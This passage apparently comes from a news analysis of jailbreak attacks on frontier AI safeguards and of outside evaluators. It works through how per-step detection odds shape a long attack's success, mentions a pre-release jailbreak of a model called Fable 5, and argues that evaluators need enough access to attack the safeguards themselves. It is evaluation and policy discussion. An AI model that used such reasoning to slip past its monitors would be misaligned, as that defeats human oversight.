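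These attacks are long, which gives OpenAI's safeguards many chances to catch them. If an attack takes 300 steps and the safeguards have an independent 1% chance of catching it at each one, the attacker would finish only about 5% of the time. The attacker's real odds are better than that, because a jailbreak that hides one step well will probably hide the next one too. Still, a jailbreak has to keep working for hours, and the one that the UK institute found for Fable 5 before the model's release often did not.

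In response, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. That is sensible even if OpenAI's filters hold, because a model with weaker filters may soon have the same abilities.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders still have few ways to check how well a company's filters work. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access", according to Johnson. An evaluator inside the company could in principle check the logs after a claim like Pliny's and tell the public whether it had any basis.

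The White House has taken up the idea too. According to Amodei, its Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

Giving evaluators access does not guarantee that they will test for jailbreaks. They could just confirm that a company has a written policy and a record of its own tests. To learn whether the safeguards work, they would have to attack them or hire someone who can, with enough time and access for a failed attack to be evidence that the safeguards hold.
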